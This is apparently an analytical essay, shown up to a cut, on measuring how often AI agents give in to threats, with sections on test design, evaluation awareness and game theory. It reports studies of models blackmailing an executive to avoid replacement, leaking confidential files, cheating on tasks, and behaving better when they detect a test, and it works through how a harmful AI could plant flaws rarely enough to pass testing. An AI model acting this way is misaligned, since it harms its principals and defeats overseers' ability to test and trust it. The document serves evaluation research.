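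Wording is another condition to vary. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested how pressure affects three small models' answers to factual questions. It compared the original script with twelve new versions, six by each of two people. On average, the new versions lowered the measured effect by 13 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. For one model, the effect of individual versions ranged from 22 points below the original's to 8 points above it. The study did not test threats to a principal, but a concession rate measured with one wording could easily be wrong by as much. With 20 runs, using ten wordings twice each is probably better than using one wording 20 times.

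The evaluator can test a selection of cells and fit a statistical model to estimate the rest. In the simplest one, each level of each condition makes concessions more or less likely by a fixed amount, whatever the other conditions are. It needs only 25 numbers, one for a baseline cell and four for each condition. Testing 500 cells 20 times each would take 10,000 queries and cost $140, about 3% of the cost of the full design.

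The drawback is that conditions may work differently in combination. Suppose an agent gives in 80% of the time when the deadline is an hour away and its instructions tell it never to lose money, but only 2% of the time otherwise. A statistical model that simply adds up the separate effects of deadline and instructions would predict a rate of about 30% when both are present and about 14% when only one is. The evaluator would underestimate the real weakness and see two others that don't exist.

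Kumar (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, tested 11 models and found combined effects of this kind. The tasks included spotting errors and recognising unanswerable questions. Some runs included a threat to the model itself, such as shutdown. Some included an instruction that discouraged the right response, such as an order to answer every question. The threat alone changed accuracy by less than three percentage points in every model. The threat and instruction together lowered accuracy by 12 to 30 points in eight models.

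An evaluator who had tested the threat and the instruction only separately would have expected the threat to make no difference to the instruction's effect. But it did, and in opposite directions for different models:

| Model | Loss of accuracy, instruction alone | Loss of accuracy, instruction and threat |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9 points | 16.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.8 points | 11.9 points |
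| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.3 points | 30.2 points |

Kumar suggests that the threat may have made the first two models more cautious. The two columns come from separate runs, though the models' accuracy without pressure was nearly the same in both. He measured wrong answers rather than concessions, so his results don't directly show how often an agent would give in to a rival.

A fitted model can also miss a sudden change between neighbouring levels. A follow-up experiment asked eight models about things that don't exist, such as the capital of an invented country, under five levels of pressure. The models correctly declined to make up an answer 88% of the time with no pressure, and 91% of the time when the instructions encouraged them to try even if uncertain. The rate dropped to 65% at the third level, where the instructions forbade them to say "I don't know". Stronger orders lowered it to 54%,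 and adding a threat of shutdown lowered it only to 52%.

An evaluator who tested only the first and last levels and assumed a straight line between them would have expected 79% at the second level instead of 91%, and would not have known which instruction caused the drop. The levels differ in kind as well as in strength, so the drop may come from one particular prohibition rather than from pressure passing a threshold. The average also hides large differences between models, since two of the eight hardly changed under the stronger orders.

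Evaluators can guard against some of these errors by adding terms for every pair of conditions. In the design with six conditions, this means estimating 240 more numbers, which is still manageable. They can also leave some cells out when fitting the model, predict the rates in those cells, and then test them. Neither precaution is likely to reveal a weakness confined to a single cell, because a random selection of 500 cells has only a 3.2% chance of including that cell.

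### Forecasting rare concessions

Some concessions are too rare for 20 or even 100 runs to reveal. If a model gives in once in 1,000 runs on average, an evaluator needs about 2,995 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it give in at least once. That costs about $42 for one cell. Testing all 15,625 cells this way would take about 47 million queries and cost about $655,000.

A developer whose model serves many principals may still care about such rates. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to estimate them from a smaller test. Some queries are more likely than others to produce an unwanted behaviour, and much of the risk comes from the few most likely to do so. As the number of queries grows, the highest probability among them tends to rise in a regular way, so an evaluator can extend the trend to larger numbers of queries than were tested.

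Suppose an evaluator writes 1,000 versions of a threat and measures how often the model gives in to each. One in 100 versions has a concession rate of at least 1%, and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least 5%. The negative natural logarithms of these two rates are 4.6 and 3.0, so going from the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000 multiplied the figure by about 0.65. If the pattern continues, the figure falls to 1.95 for the top 1 in 10,000 and 1.27 for the top 1 in 100,000, which correspond to concession rates of about 14% and 28%. Jones and colleagues extrapolate on the same principle, but they fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities instead of two points.

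In their tests on requests for dangerous information, they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% underestimated the risk. A simpler method, which fitted a standard distribution to all the probabilities, underestimated it 72% of the time.

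Another of their experiments is closer to a test of concessions. They gave a model many different system prompts (the instructions a company writes for its agent) and asked it to choose between two actions, one of them undesirable. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the undesirable choice were off by five percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no prompt in the small test had pushed that probability above 50%. An evaluator most needs a forecast in those cases, because the test itself has shown no serious problem.

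The method saves less when the evaluator has to measure each probability by repeated runs. Jones and colleagues took 100 answers per query in one experiment, and 500 where fewer than ten queries had produced the behaviour. Running each of 1,000 versions of a threat 100 times would cost about $1,400. Jones and colleagues suggest saving money by stopping early on queries whose probabilities are unlikely to be among the highest. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes measuring very small probabilities by sampling from the model's internal activations, which could supply better inputs for such forecasts. This requires access to those activations, so it would suit developers and owners of open-weight copies.

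This kind of forecast is more useful to a developer than to a threatener. It can indicate that one in 100,000 versions of a threat probably makes the model give in more than a quarter of the time, but not which one. The developer can use this to decide whether to strengthen the model before release, while the threatener would still have to find that version.

Jones and colleagues assume that the later queries come from the same source as the ones tested, but acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. A rival who rewrites his threat after each refusal could reach a high concession rate much sooner than forecast.

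## Checking whether test results hold for a deployed agent

A concession map describes a model under test conditions, but the rival in the bidding example would be threatening a working product. That product gives the model tools and instructions the rival hasn't seen, and may have a person sign off on its decisions. If the company gives an evaluator access to the complete agent, the evaluator can make the same threats to it and to the public model. The difference between the two concession rates is the error an outsider would make by using the public model's rate to predict the agent's.

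### Instructions the outsider hasn't seen

Suppose the company bought its bidding agent from a software vendor. The vendor wrote the system prompt, which is the same for every customer, and the company added private instructions, such as how badly it wants this contract. Both texts can change how the agent responds to threats.

In 2025, Anthropic published experiments showing that a line or two of instructions can greatly change a model's behaviour. In one, Claude Opus 4 managed a fictional company's email with one of eight goals, each in conflict with the company's plans. When a supposed competitor asked for confidential documents, the model leaked them in 2% of runs if its goal was to put ethical principles first, and in 84% if its goal was individual autonomy. In another experiment, the model could blackmail an executive who was about to replace it. It did so in 96% of runs, and in 37%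 after the researchers added instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage.

These experiments measured misconduct rather than concessions, so the numbers don't apply to the bidding agent. But they suggest that a company shouldn't assume its agent will never give in just because it told the agent not to.

To find out which text matters, the evaluator can run the same threat on the bare model, then add the vendor's prompt, then add the company's instructions as well. Suppose the model gives in on 4 of 100 runs on its own, 6 with the vendor's prompt, and 35 with both. The company's instructions account for most of the difference, and a rival who had probed only the bare model would have underestimated the rate by about 31 percentage points. The vendor should repeat the test with several customers' instructions, since some customers permit concessions and others forbid them, and an average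 across both groups may not match the rate for any customer.

### Tools, memory and human approval

In a bare test of the bidding example, the model has to guess how likely the rival is to carry out his threat. If it guesses 50%, staying in costs $15,000 on average, so it withdraws and loses $10,000. The deployed agent may be able to search the news. If it finds that the rival has threatened nine other firms and never run a campaign, it might put the chance at 10%. Staying in then costs $3,000 on average, so it refuses to withdraw.

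This mismatch would appear in the agent's logs as searches made just before the decision. The evaluator can measure its effect in a copy of the deployment where the tools work but outgoing messages are not delivered. The tools' responses need to be consistent with one another. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI has warned that its more capable models notice inconsistent responses more easily, even in simulations built from real conversations.

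An agent that keeps memory between conversations is harder to study than a public model that starts each one fresh. If the agent has stored a note about an earlier threat, it may respond differently to a later one. To test for this, the evaluator can send the agent two threats in a row and compare its answers to the second with those of an agent that receives the same threat as its first. The evaluator has to restore the memory to its original state before each new pair, or the later runs will depend on the earlier ones.

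A human approval step can change the concession rate in either direction. Suppose the agent recommends withdrawing after 40% of threats, and the sales director approves a quarter of those recommendations but overrules 5% of its recommendations to stay in. The company gives in to 10% + 3% = 13% of threats, about a third of the agent's own rate. The evaluator can find such a gap by comparing the agent's recommendations with what the company finally did, or by running a drill with the company's consent. An outsider can do neither, so for him the approval step brings back most of the difficulty of predicting a human negotiator, unless the director approves whatever the agent recommends.

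### Fine-tuning and new versions

A company can also *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on the company's own data. This changes the model's parameters, so it could affect every cell in the map. The evaluator can detect such effects by running the original and fine-tuned models on identical prompts. Including the same requests without threats is useful, because a model trained on years of friendly emails to customers may have become more obliging in general rather than more responsive to threats.

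The provider of a hosted model may replace the version behind a name without telling anyone. A jump in the concession rate when nothing in the deployment has changed would suggest this. To check for it, the evaluator could run a fixed set of 20 scenarios 20 times each every week, which would cost about $5.60 a week at the prices assumed earlier. These 400 runs would almost certainly reveal a rise in the average rate from 5% to 15%. The evaluator should also record the exact version with every result, and use a fixed version where the provider offers one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends version-locked copies for testing open-weight models.

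Changing one component at a time helps the evaluator find the cause of a mismatch, but the separate effects may not add up to the combined effect, as Kumar's experiments showed. The company therefore has to test the complete agent to learn how often it gives in to threats.

### When the model recognises the test

Even tests on a complete copy of the agent can give the wrong rate for how often it gives in if the model realises that the threat isn't real. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*.

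Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 behaves differently when it believes it is being evaluated. In the blackmail scenario, Anthropic instructed the model to decide, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. The model classified the scenario as an evaluation in 64.8% of 500 runs and as real in 21.4%, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it classified as real and 6.5% of those it classified as evaluations.

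In this experiment the model made a threat rather than conceding to one, so the results don't show whether recognizing a test would raise or lower a concession rate. They do show that an average can mislead, because the blackmail rate over all the runs with a verdict was about 19%, a third of the rate in the runs the model called real. An evaluator of the bidding agent should therefore report the concession rate separately for runs in which the model mentions a test.

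Anthropic was cautious about the result because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. The runs also weren't randomly divided by whether the model called the scenario real, so whatever led it to do so in some runs may also have made it more likely to blackmail.

#### How often models notice

Newer models often recognise tests, though researchers measure this in different ways. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the four open-weight models among them scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Within each of the three closed-model families, the newest model scored highest.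 In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of US models.

These scores measure what models can do when asked, and models may think less often about whether they are being tested when nobody asks. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, the models' visible reasoning suggested suspicion of a test in 19% of single-turn runs, but only 6% of runs where the model kept acting and seeing the results.

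A model can also recognise a test without saying so, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5, so Anthropic's researchers look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's figures for the later Mythos 5.2. These signs appeared to be connected to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

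#### What the model thinks the test is for

Infobae reports a recent comparison in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six OpenAI models respected warnings, then compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, even though they were more likely to mention being evaluated there. They mentioned it in 57% to 84% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 5% to 24% of the real cases.

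The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they matched tests to real cases only approximately.

In a test of concessions, the model's response may depend on what it thinks the evaluator wants. If it thinks the evaluator is checking whether it can resist manipulation, it may refuse a demand that it would accept from a real rival. If it thinks the evaluator wants it to minimise losses, it may withdraw. The effect can be unpredictable. In one run in *SayDo*, the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in what looked like a test, then decided that it was probably expected to take the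 action, and took it.

Whether recognising a test changes behaviour seems to depend on the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that open-weight reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not their reasoning mentioned a test, while Aranguri and Bloom found that mentioning one made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often.

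Two successive versions of the same model can also differ. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that was easy to cheat on, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, an evaluator who found that recognising a test didn't affect one version's behaviour would have to check again after the next update.

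#### How to check a threat test

An evaluator can adapt peralice's method to the bidding agent by running the same threats with and without a line saying that this is a test. If the agent concedes equally often in both cases, test recognition is probably less of a worry, though being told about a test may affect a model differently from suspecting one.

The evaluator can also ask the model to tell the probes apart from records of the agent's real work, as Li and colleagues did. They argue that if a model answers honestly and still can't tell them apart when asked, it is unlikely to do so unprompted. The real records should come from the same model, because Li and colleagues found that which model had written a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed.

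If the probes are easy to spot, the evaluator should make them more realistic. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) recommends rewriting tests to resemble real use and varying their templates. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic now builds some tests from real internal transcripts. For the bidding agent, the evaluator could copy the emails and files from a past tender and add the rival's threat at a point where one might have arrived. Access to the company's records gives the evaluator an advantage over an outsider, who would have to invent this material.

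### An agent that can't tell tests from real use

If tests and real use look exactly alike, an agent can't save its bad behaviour for real use. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), studies this case for an AI that may have harmful aims. The AI has *imperfect recall*, meaning it doesn't remember earlier tests and can't tell whether the present task is another one. They show that testing then exposes an AI that misbehaves and also gives the AI a reason to behave well.

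Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that an agent that misbehaves with some probability becomes exponentially less likely to go undetected as the number of tests grows. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a coding assistant that is equally likely to be harmless or harmful. The harmful type plants a security flaw in 1% of its tasks. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests without a flaw, the probability that it is harmful falls from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000.

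A harmful AI that plans ahead would misbehave less often than 1% of the time. Suppose that it gains only from planting flaws in real use, and that the company deploys it only if it passes all N tests. If it plants a flaw with probability p each time, its expected gain is proportional to

(1 − p)^N × p

The first factor is the chance of passing every test, and the second is the AI's gain per task afterwards. Their product is largest at p = 1/(N + 1). With 1,000 tests, the AI has about a 37% chance of passing them all. If it does, it plants about ten flaws in 10,000 real tasks. With 2,000 tests, its chance of passing is still about 37%, but it plants only about five flaws. More tests therefore limit the damage without making the AI easier to catch. If the AI also gains even a thousandth as much from doing a task honestly as from planting a flaw, its best choice with 1,000 tests is never to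 plant one.

#### What carries over to concessions

The argument about exposure applies to concessions as long as the model starts each conversation afresh and receives the same text in the test and in use. If it gives in to a particular threat 1% of the time, the chance that it refuses in all of 1,000 probes is about 0.004%. This calculation depends only on the fixed rate, not on why the model gives in.

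However, a single failure means much less here than in the coding assistant example, where one planted flaw proves that the AI is harmful. One concession in 1,000 probes is of little use to a threatener, who needs to know whether the rate is high enough to make threats profitable. The theory also assumes that the tester can recognise every failure, but an agent that buys the rival off with a counter-offer may appear firm in a test that records only withdrawals.

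The incentive to behave well doesn't carry over automatically either, because it requires an AI that cares what happens after the test. A model that withdraws because it expects to lose less that way has no particular reason to hide it. A model that did care about later threats to its principal might refuse to withdraw in case the threat was a probe, but it would have to reason beyond the current conversation.

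#### When some real threats look different

The assumption most likely to fail for a deployed agent is that tests and real use look alike. Chen and colleagues find that testing can still expose a harmful AI even if the AI has some information about whether it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues show how testing can fail when that information is conclusive. If the AI often sees something in real use that could never appear in a test, it can behave well until it does, and so pass every test, however many are run. If such signs are rare in real use but tests often contain clear signs that they are tests, a task with neither kind of sign is probably real. The AI may then misbehave on such tasks, so a test without any signs can catch it.

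The bidding agent could produce the same pattern without any intention to deceive. Suppose it always gives in when a rival backs a threat with a signed advertising agency contract, and never gives in otherwise. Suppose also that 20% of real threats come with such a contract. An evaluator who ran 300 probes without a contract would see no concessions and put the rate below 1%, when the agent would give in to 20% of real threats. Running 3,000 of the same probes would only make the wrong estimate look more precise. The evaluator needs to include the kinds of evidence that accompany real threats, and report the rates with and without them.

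### A target that holds out to mislead

So far, the target has responded to each threat as it would to any other. But a target that knows a rival is studying it could refuse to give in now in order to influence what the rival does later.

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, analysed how much a returning buyer can gain by rejecting good offers to bring the price down. If she values future purchases less than present ones, the seller can use a pricing method whose average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If she values them equally, the seller's total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds with any method.

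The bidding company could do the same with real threats. If the rival is sure to run his campaign, refusing costs the company $20,000 more than withdrawing. Suppose that he would never try again after one refusal, but would otherwise make the same demand once a year, with the company giving in each time. If a loss next year counts d times as much as the same loss this year, refusing now saves $10,000 × d/(1 − d) in later years. This is more than $20,000 when d is above two thirds, so a reasonably patient company would refuse even though withdrawing costs less this year.

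A target loses nothing by refusing a threat in a probe, because no campaign follows. If it can tell probes from real threats, it could refuse in probes but give in to real threats, so its refusals in probes are weaker evidence of firmness than refusals of real threats.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan et al., 2019) studies games where a *leader* commits to a strategy and a *follower* responds. The leader learns the follower's preferences from its responses, so the follower can deceive the leader by responding as if it had different preferences. This may lead the leader to choose a much worse strategy. The leader can reduce the loss by planning for deception, but finding the best plan can be computationally intractable, whereas it is easy without deception. The rival is in the leader's position if he uses the agent's answers to decide whether to threaten it. An agent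 that would give in could mislead him by answering like one that never does.

If an agent is only imitating one that refuses threats, but still refuses when the real threat arrives, then the probes predicted its behavior correctly and the rival loses nothing by relying on them. Probing misleads him only if the agent refuses in the probes and then gives in to the real threat.

A model without memory across conversations can't refuse early and accept later as the buyer does, but it can follow a fixed rule, such as refusing whenever a threat looks like a test. Each copy can apply the rule without remembering or planning anything. Kovařík and colleagues mention the case of the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. A language model could acquire such a rule from its training or from a line in its instructions.

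An agent with stored memory could note that a rival keeps sending similar threats, refuse them while the stakes are low, and give in to a large one. To check for this, the evaluator can send increasingly large threats to an agent that keeps its memory, then compare its answer to the last threat with a fresh copy's answer to the same threat.

If a developer trained a model to refuse whenever it suspected a probe, in order to discourage threateners, the model would also refuse in the developer's own tests. Those tests would then no longer show how often it gives in to real threats.

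## Working out whether threats pay once the results are known

Someone who knows how often an agent gives in can calculate whether threatening it would pay. In the bidding example, the rival gains g = $10,000 if the agent withdraws and loses k = $2,000 if it refuses and he runs the campaign. With a concession rate of q, his average gain per threat is

qg − (1 − q)k

The *break-even rate*, q*, is the concession rate at which this average is zero. Setting the expression to zero and solving for q gives

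q* = k / (g + k)

In the bidding example, the break-even rate is $2,000 / $12,000, or about 16.7%. Each percentage point above that rate adds $120 to the rival's average gain.

The formula leaves out the $30,000 of harm to the company, which matters to the rival only because it may make the agent more willing to withdraw. But the company can lose far more than he gains. If the agent gives in 30% of the time and the rival runs the campaign after every refusal, then on average each threat earns him $1,600 and costs the company $24,000.

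Making an agent slightly firmer can therefore leave the company worse off. At a concession rate of 60%, the company loses an average of $18,000 per threat. If the developer lowers the rate to 45%, the rival still gains an average of $3,400 per threat and so still has reason to threaten, but the company's average loss rises to $21,000 because the rival carries out the campaign more often. The company benefits only once the rate falls below 16.7%, when the rival no longer has reason to threaten it.

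### What a map adds

Suppose a concession map has ten cells, and the model gives in 5% of the time in nine of them and 30% of the time in the tenth. A rival without the map might threaten in a cell chosen at random.

| Where the rival makes his threat | Concession rate | His average result |
|---|---|---|
| One of the nine firm cells | 5% | −$1,400 |
| The weak cell | 30% | +$1,600 |
| A cell chosen at random | 7.5% | −$1,100 |

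A rival who cares only about money leaves the company alone if he doesn't have the map, because threatening it would lose him money. The map lets him target the weak cell and profit. An evaluator who reported only the average rate of 7.5% would wrongly conclude that threats don't pay. If the developer lowered the rate in the weak cell to 10%, a threat there would lose the rival $800 on average, and the map would no longer help him.

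The cell with the highest concession rate isn't always the most profitable. Suppose the rival demands money instead of a withdrawal, and the agent gives in less often as the demand grows:

| Demand | Concession rate | Break-even rate | Rival's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 60% | 50% | $400 |
| $10,000 | 30% | 16.7% | $1,600 |
| $50,000 | 5% | 3.8% | $600 |

A concession rate of 5% is above the break-even rate for a demand of $50,000, even though it looks safe. Evaluators should therefore report each cell's concession rate next to its break-even rate.

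To exploit a weak cell, the rival must create its conditions. He can choose the harm he threatens and the deadline he sets, but not the company's private instructions. If the model is weak only under instructions that one company in ten uses, the map helps him only if he can identify those companies.

The attacker also has to believe that the result holds for the agent in use. Suppose he thinks the deployed agent gives in either 30% of the time, as the map shows, or 5% of the time. His threat pays on average only if the probability of the 30% rate is above about 47%. Sampling error makes the 30% figure itself uncertain, because six concessions in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate of 12%, at which he would lose money.

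At the prices assumed earlier, probing the model to map 101 scenarios costs about $283, less than the average gain from a single threat in the weak cell. If the model reasons at length, the same map costs about $2,100, and a rival with only one target would lose $500 on average. If he has 20 targets whose agents run on the same model, the cost falls to $105 per target.

### When a threatener can back down for free

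So far, the rival has run his campaign after every refusal. Suppose he does so only with probability p and otherwise drops the matter at no cost. A refusal then costs him p × $2,000 on average, and the break-even rate becomes

q* = pk / (g + pk)

| Share of refusals followed by the campaign | Break-even rate |
|---|---|
| All | 16.7% |
| One third | 6.25% |
| One tenth | 2.0% |
| None | 0% |

One third is also the follow-through rate at which withdrawing and staying in cost the company the same on average. If the rival follows through slightly more often than that, the agent has a reason to withdraw, and his threats pay if the agent concedes to more than about 6% of them.

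A rival who never carries out his threats profits from any concession rate above zero. An agent that knew he was bluffing would always refuse, since conceding to a bluff prevents no harm. But the agent has to judge this from a message, and in preliminary experiments by Oesterheld and colleagues, models often gave in even to threats that would have hurt nobody. Failing to carry out a threat would normally damage the rival's credibility, but it does little damage if each company sees only the threat made to itself.

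Firmness alone is therefore a weak defence against bluffers, because a developer can hardly guarantee that the model will never give in. Bluffing is less likely to pay if sending a threat has a cost. If the risk of prosecution costs a bluffer an average of $500 per threat, his break-even rate rises from zero to 5%.

### How testing can help a target that refuses

A map that shows refusals in every cell protects the company, because the rival can see, without running a campaign, that a threat would lose him money. The usual way to show firmness is to refuse real threats and suffer the consequences.

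In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1978) imagined a chain store with branches in 20 towns, each with one potential competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter the market, and the store responds to each entry by sharing the market or starting a price war that hurts both sides. In the last town, the store has no later competitor to deter, so it shares. The last competitor can foresee this, so a price war in the nineteenth town wouldn't deter it, and the store shares there too. The same reasoning applies back to the first town. Selten accepted the logic but found it more believable that a store would fight early on to scare off the rest.

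*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) explain how it could be rational for a store to fight competitors that enter its market. Both papers assume that competitors see a small chance that the store is a kind that always fights. An ordinary store then has reason to fight the early entrants, because sharing the market once would reveal that it is ordinary. The early competitors expect either kind of store to fight, so they stay out.

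The company in the bidding example could build a reputation in the same way. Suppose it will face 20 rivals, one after another. If it gives in to all of them, it loses $200,000. If it refuses the first and the campaign scares off the other 19, it loses $30,000. A company that would rather give in can therefore pass for one that never does, at least until few rivals are left. The last rival knows that an ordinary company gains nothing more by refusing him. He stays away only if he thinks there is at least a five-in-six chance that the company always refuses, because his threat breaks even when the chance of the company giving in is one in six.

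Probing makes it harder to bluff about resisting threats. A model that starts every conversation afresh has no reputation to build, so if it would give in to a real threat, it will probably also give in to a matching probe. This helps companies that really do refuse to give in, because they can show it without enduring a campaign of threats, but it removes the protection that uncertainty gave to companies that were bluffing. Whether public testing reduces threats overall therefore depends on how firmly the popular models resist them.

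A rival also has to verify that the model he tests is the one he will face. Kovařík and colleagues describe this as a general limit of simulation, since the other side might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it. A company could likewise let rivals test a model that resists threats and then deploy one that gives in more easily. A rival who suspects this has less reason to be deterred by the refusals he sees.

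### Should an agent refuse because it might be in a test?

If an agent can't tell whether a threat is real or a probe, its answer may affect whether a real threat follows. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* makes the general argument that an agent that is probably in a simulation, and cares about the real world, has reason to act as it wants the observer to expect.

Suppose the rival runs one probe and makes the real threat only if the model gives in. If the agent's policy is to withdraw, the rival sees this in the probe and makes the threat, and the company loses $10,000. If the policy is to refuse, the rival sees that and leaves the company alone, so refusing is the better policy.

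The answer is less clear for an agent that decides only how to answer the message in front of it. If it expects its other copy to withdraw, the message is equally likely to be the probe or the real threat. Refusing saves $10,000 if the message is the probe and costs an extra $20,000 if it is the real threat, so withdrawing is better on average. If it expects its other copy to refuse, it should refuse too, because the rival makes no real threat after a refusal, so any threat it sees must be a probe. Withdrawing and refusing are therefore both stable, since each is the best choice for a copy that expects the other to do the same. The agent reliably settles on refusing, the better of the two, only if it sees that all its copies will answer alike and chooses for all of them together.

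The argument also requires uncertainty about whether the interaction is real. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. In one version, the players first watch a simulation of themselves playing, but the simulated players have nothing to watch. The real players therefore know they are real, and mutual betrayal is still the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. If the simulated players also watch simulations, nobody can be sure of being real, and the players can sustain cooperation. However, this also lets one player extort the other, for example by demanding to betray him occasionally and threatening to end all cooperation if he objects.

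A more basic objection is that a language model probably acquired its response to threats from text written by people and from later training for other purposes, such as being helpful, rather than from any such reasoning. For the same reason, *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* claims only that certain results follow if an AI agent behaves rationally, which nothing guarantees. A model that gives in because it usually does what people ask won't become firmer just because someone might be testing it.

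This objection weakens the prediction that models will refuse, but it doesn't remove the benefit of refusing. The rival cares about how often the model gives in, whatever the cause. A developer who trains the model chooses one policy for every copy, so the argument for refusal applies more directly to the developer than to the model.

### Simulation games

In the simulation games of Kovařík and colleagues, the player who chooses to look (the simulator) gets the value of his best response to what he sees, minus an amount c for looking.

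If c is negative, meaning that someone pays him to simulate, he always does so because he gains both information and money. The other player then knows that he will see her choice before acting. She effectively moves first, so she can pick the action to which his best response suits her most.

In the bidding example, suppose the rival either threatens and follows through or does nothing. Without simulation, there are two kinds of equilibrium: one in which the rival threatens and the agent withdraws, and one in which the rival stays away because the agent would refuse. If someone pays the rival a dollar to simulate the agent, he always does so before deciding whether to threaten. His decision then depends on how the agent would respond, so the agent does best by refusing, and only the outcome without a threat remains. Kovařík and colleagues find a similar effect in the Threat Game and in Chicken,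 where subsidised simulation removes the equilibrium that favours the simulator.

The sign of c, the cost of a probe, matters even if the amount is tiny. A probe costs about a cent, and the equilibrium with threats still exists at any positive cost. A rival who is certain that the agent will withdraw has nothing to learn, so he threatens without looking. An agent that is certain to receive a threat whatever it does saves money by withdrawing. If simulation is free but not subsidised, there can still be equilibria in which the rival doesn't always look. Publishing the results of refusal tests would therefore help a company only if its rivals consult them.

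Cheaper simulation doesn't always make simulation more common, either. In another equilibrium of the bidding example, the rival simulates two thirds of the time and otherwise threatens blindly, whatever simulating costs. This leaves the agent indifferent between withdrawing, which always costs $10,000, and refusing, which costs $30,000 a third of the time. The cost of simulating instead affects how often the agent withdraws, which is about 86% of the time when simulating costs $283 and nearly always as the cost approaches zero.

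These results depend on Kovařík and colleagues' assumption that a simulator who has learned the other player's action always responds in the way that is best for him, and so never carries out a non-credible threat. A rival who finds out that the agent refuses then leaves it alone by assumption. This matters more for threats than for most other subjects because the danger comes from threateners who have bound themselves to go ahead. If the rival is committed to the campaign whatever the simulation shows, the agent's firmness doesn't protect the company. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption limits how widely their results apply. The results support the claim that refusal deters a threatener only when he runs the simulation before committing himself.

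#### When simulation makes things worse

The ability to simulate can hurt the person who has it. In one game that Kovařík and colleagues analyse, the simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1 if nobody can simulate. If someone pays the simulator to simulate, the other player can commit to an action she would otherwise avoid, and the simulator then gets 1 while she gets 2. The ability to check may also hurt the rival in the bidding example, since he could do better if the agent believed he would threaten without checking.

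Simulation can also harm both players. For example, two people can start a business that would earn each of them 100. One of them protects the profits with a four-letter password. The other could steal the money by guessing it, but a wrong guess sends him to prison. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so he doesn't try, and the business goes ahead. If he can easily simulate his partner's choice of password, he will steal the money. She foresees this and turns down the partnership, so neither earns the 100.

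The bidding company might turn down a joint venture for a similar reason, if a partner could use the public model to find out which threats would work against the company's agent. A count of threats and concessions would miss the value lost when such deals aren't made.

### Learning the rate instead of the next answer

In the games described so far, the simulator learns the other player's exact action, including the result of any random choice. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, the simulator learns only the exact probability of each action, which is closer to what probing reveals.

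In the password example, if a random number generator picks the password, the simulator learns only that all passwords are equally likely, so the partners can safely go into business. The paper proves that in some games, this kind of simulation allows better outcomes for both players, while simulation that reveals exact actions does not.

In other games, the cost of simulation destroys its benefit. Suppose Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot either splits a $40,000 profit with her or steals the loan. Lending pays for her if the robot is honest more than 83.3% of the time. Once Alice has paid to learn the robot's honesty rate, she will lend at any rate above that, so Bob has no reason to build a robot that is much more honest. But at a rate just above the threshold, Alice gains almost nothing from lending and can't recover the cost of simulation. She therefore stops simulating, which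 leaves her with no reason to trust Bob.

A target of threats can adjust its policy slightly in the same way. If an agent withdraws 16% of the time, just below the rival's break-even rate, a rival who learns this has no more reason to threaten it than if it always refused. The company needs the rival to stay away and, unlike Alice, doesn't need him to gain from looking.

#### A negative result and whether it applies

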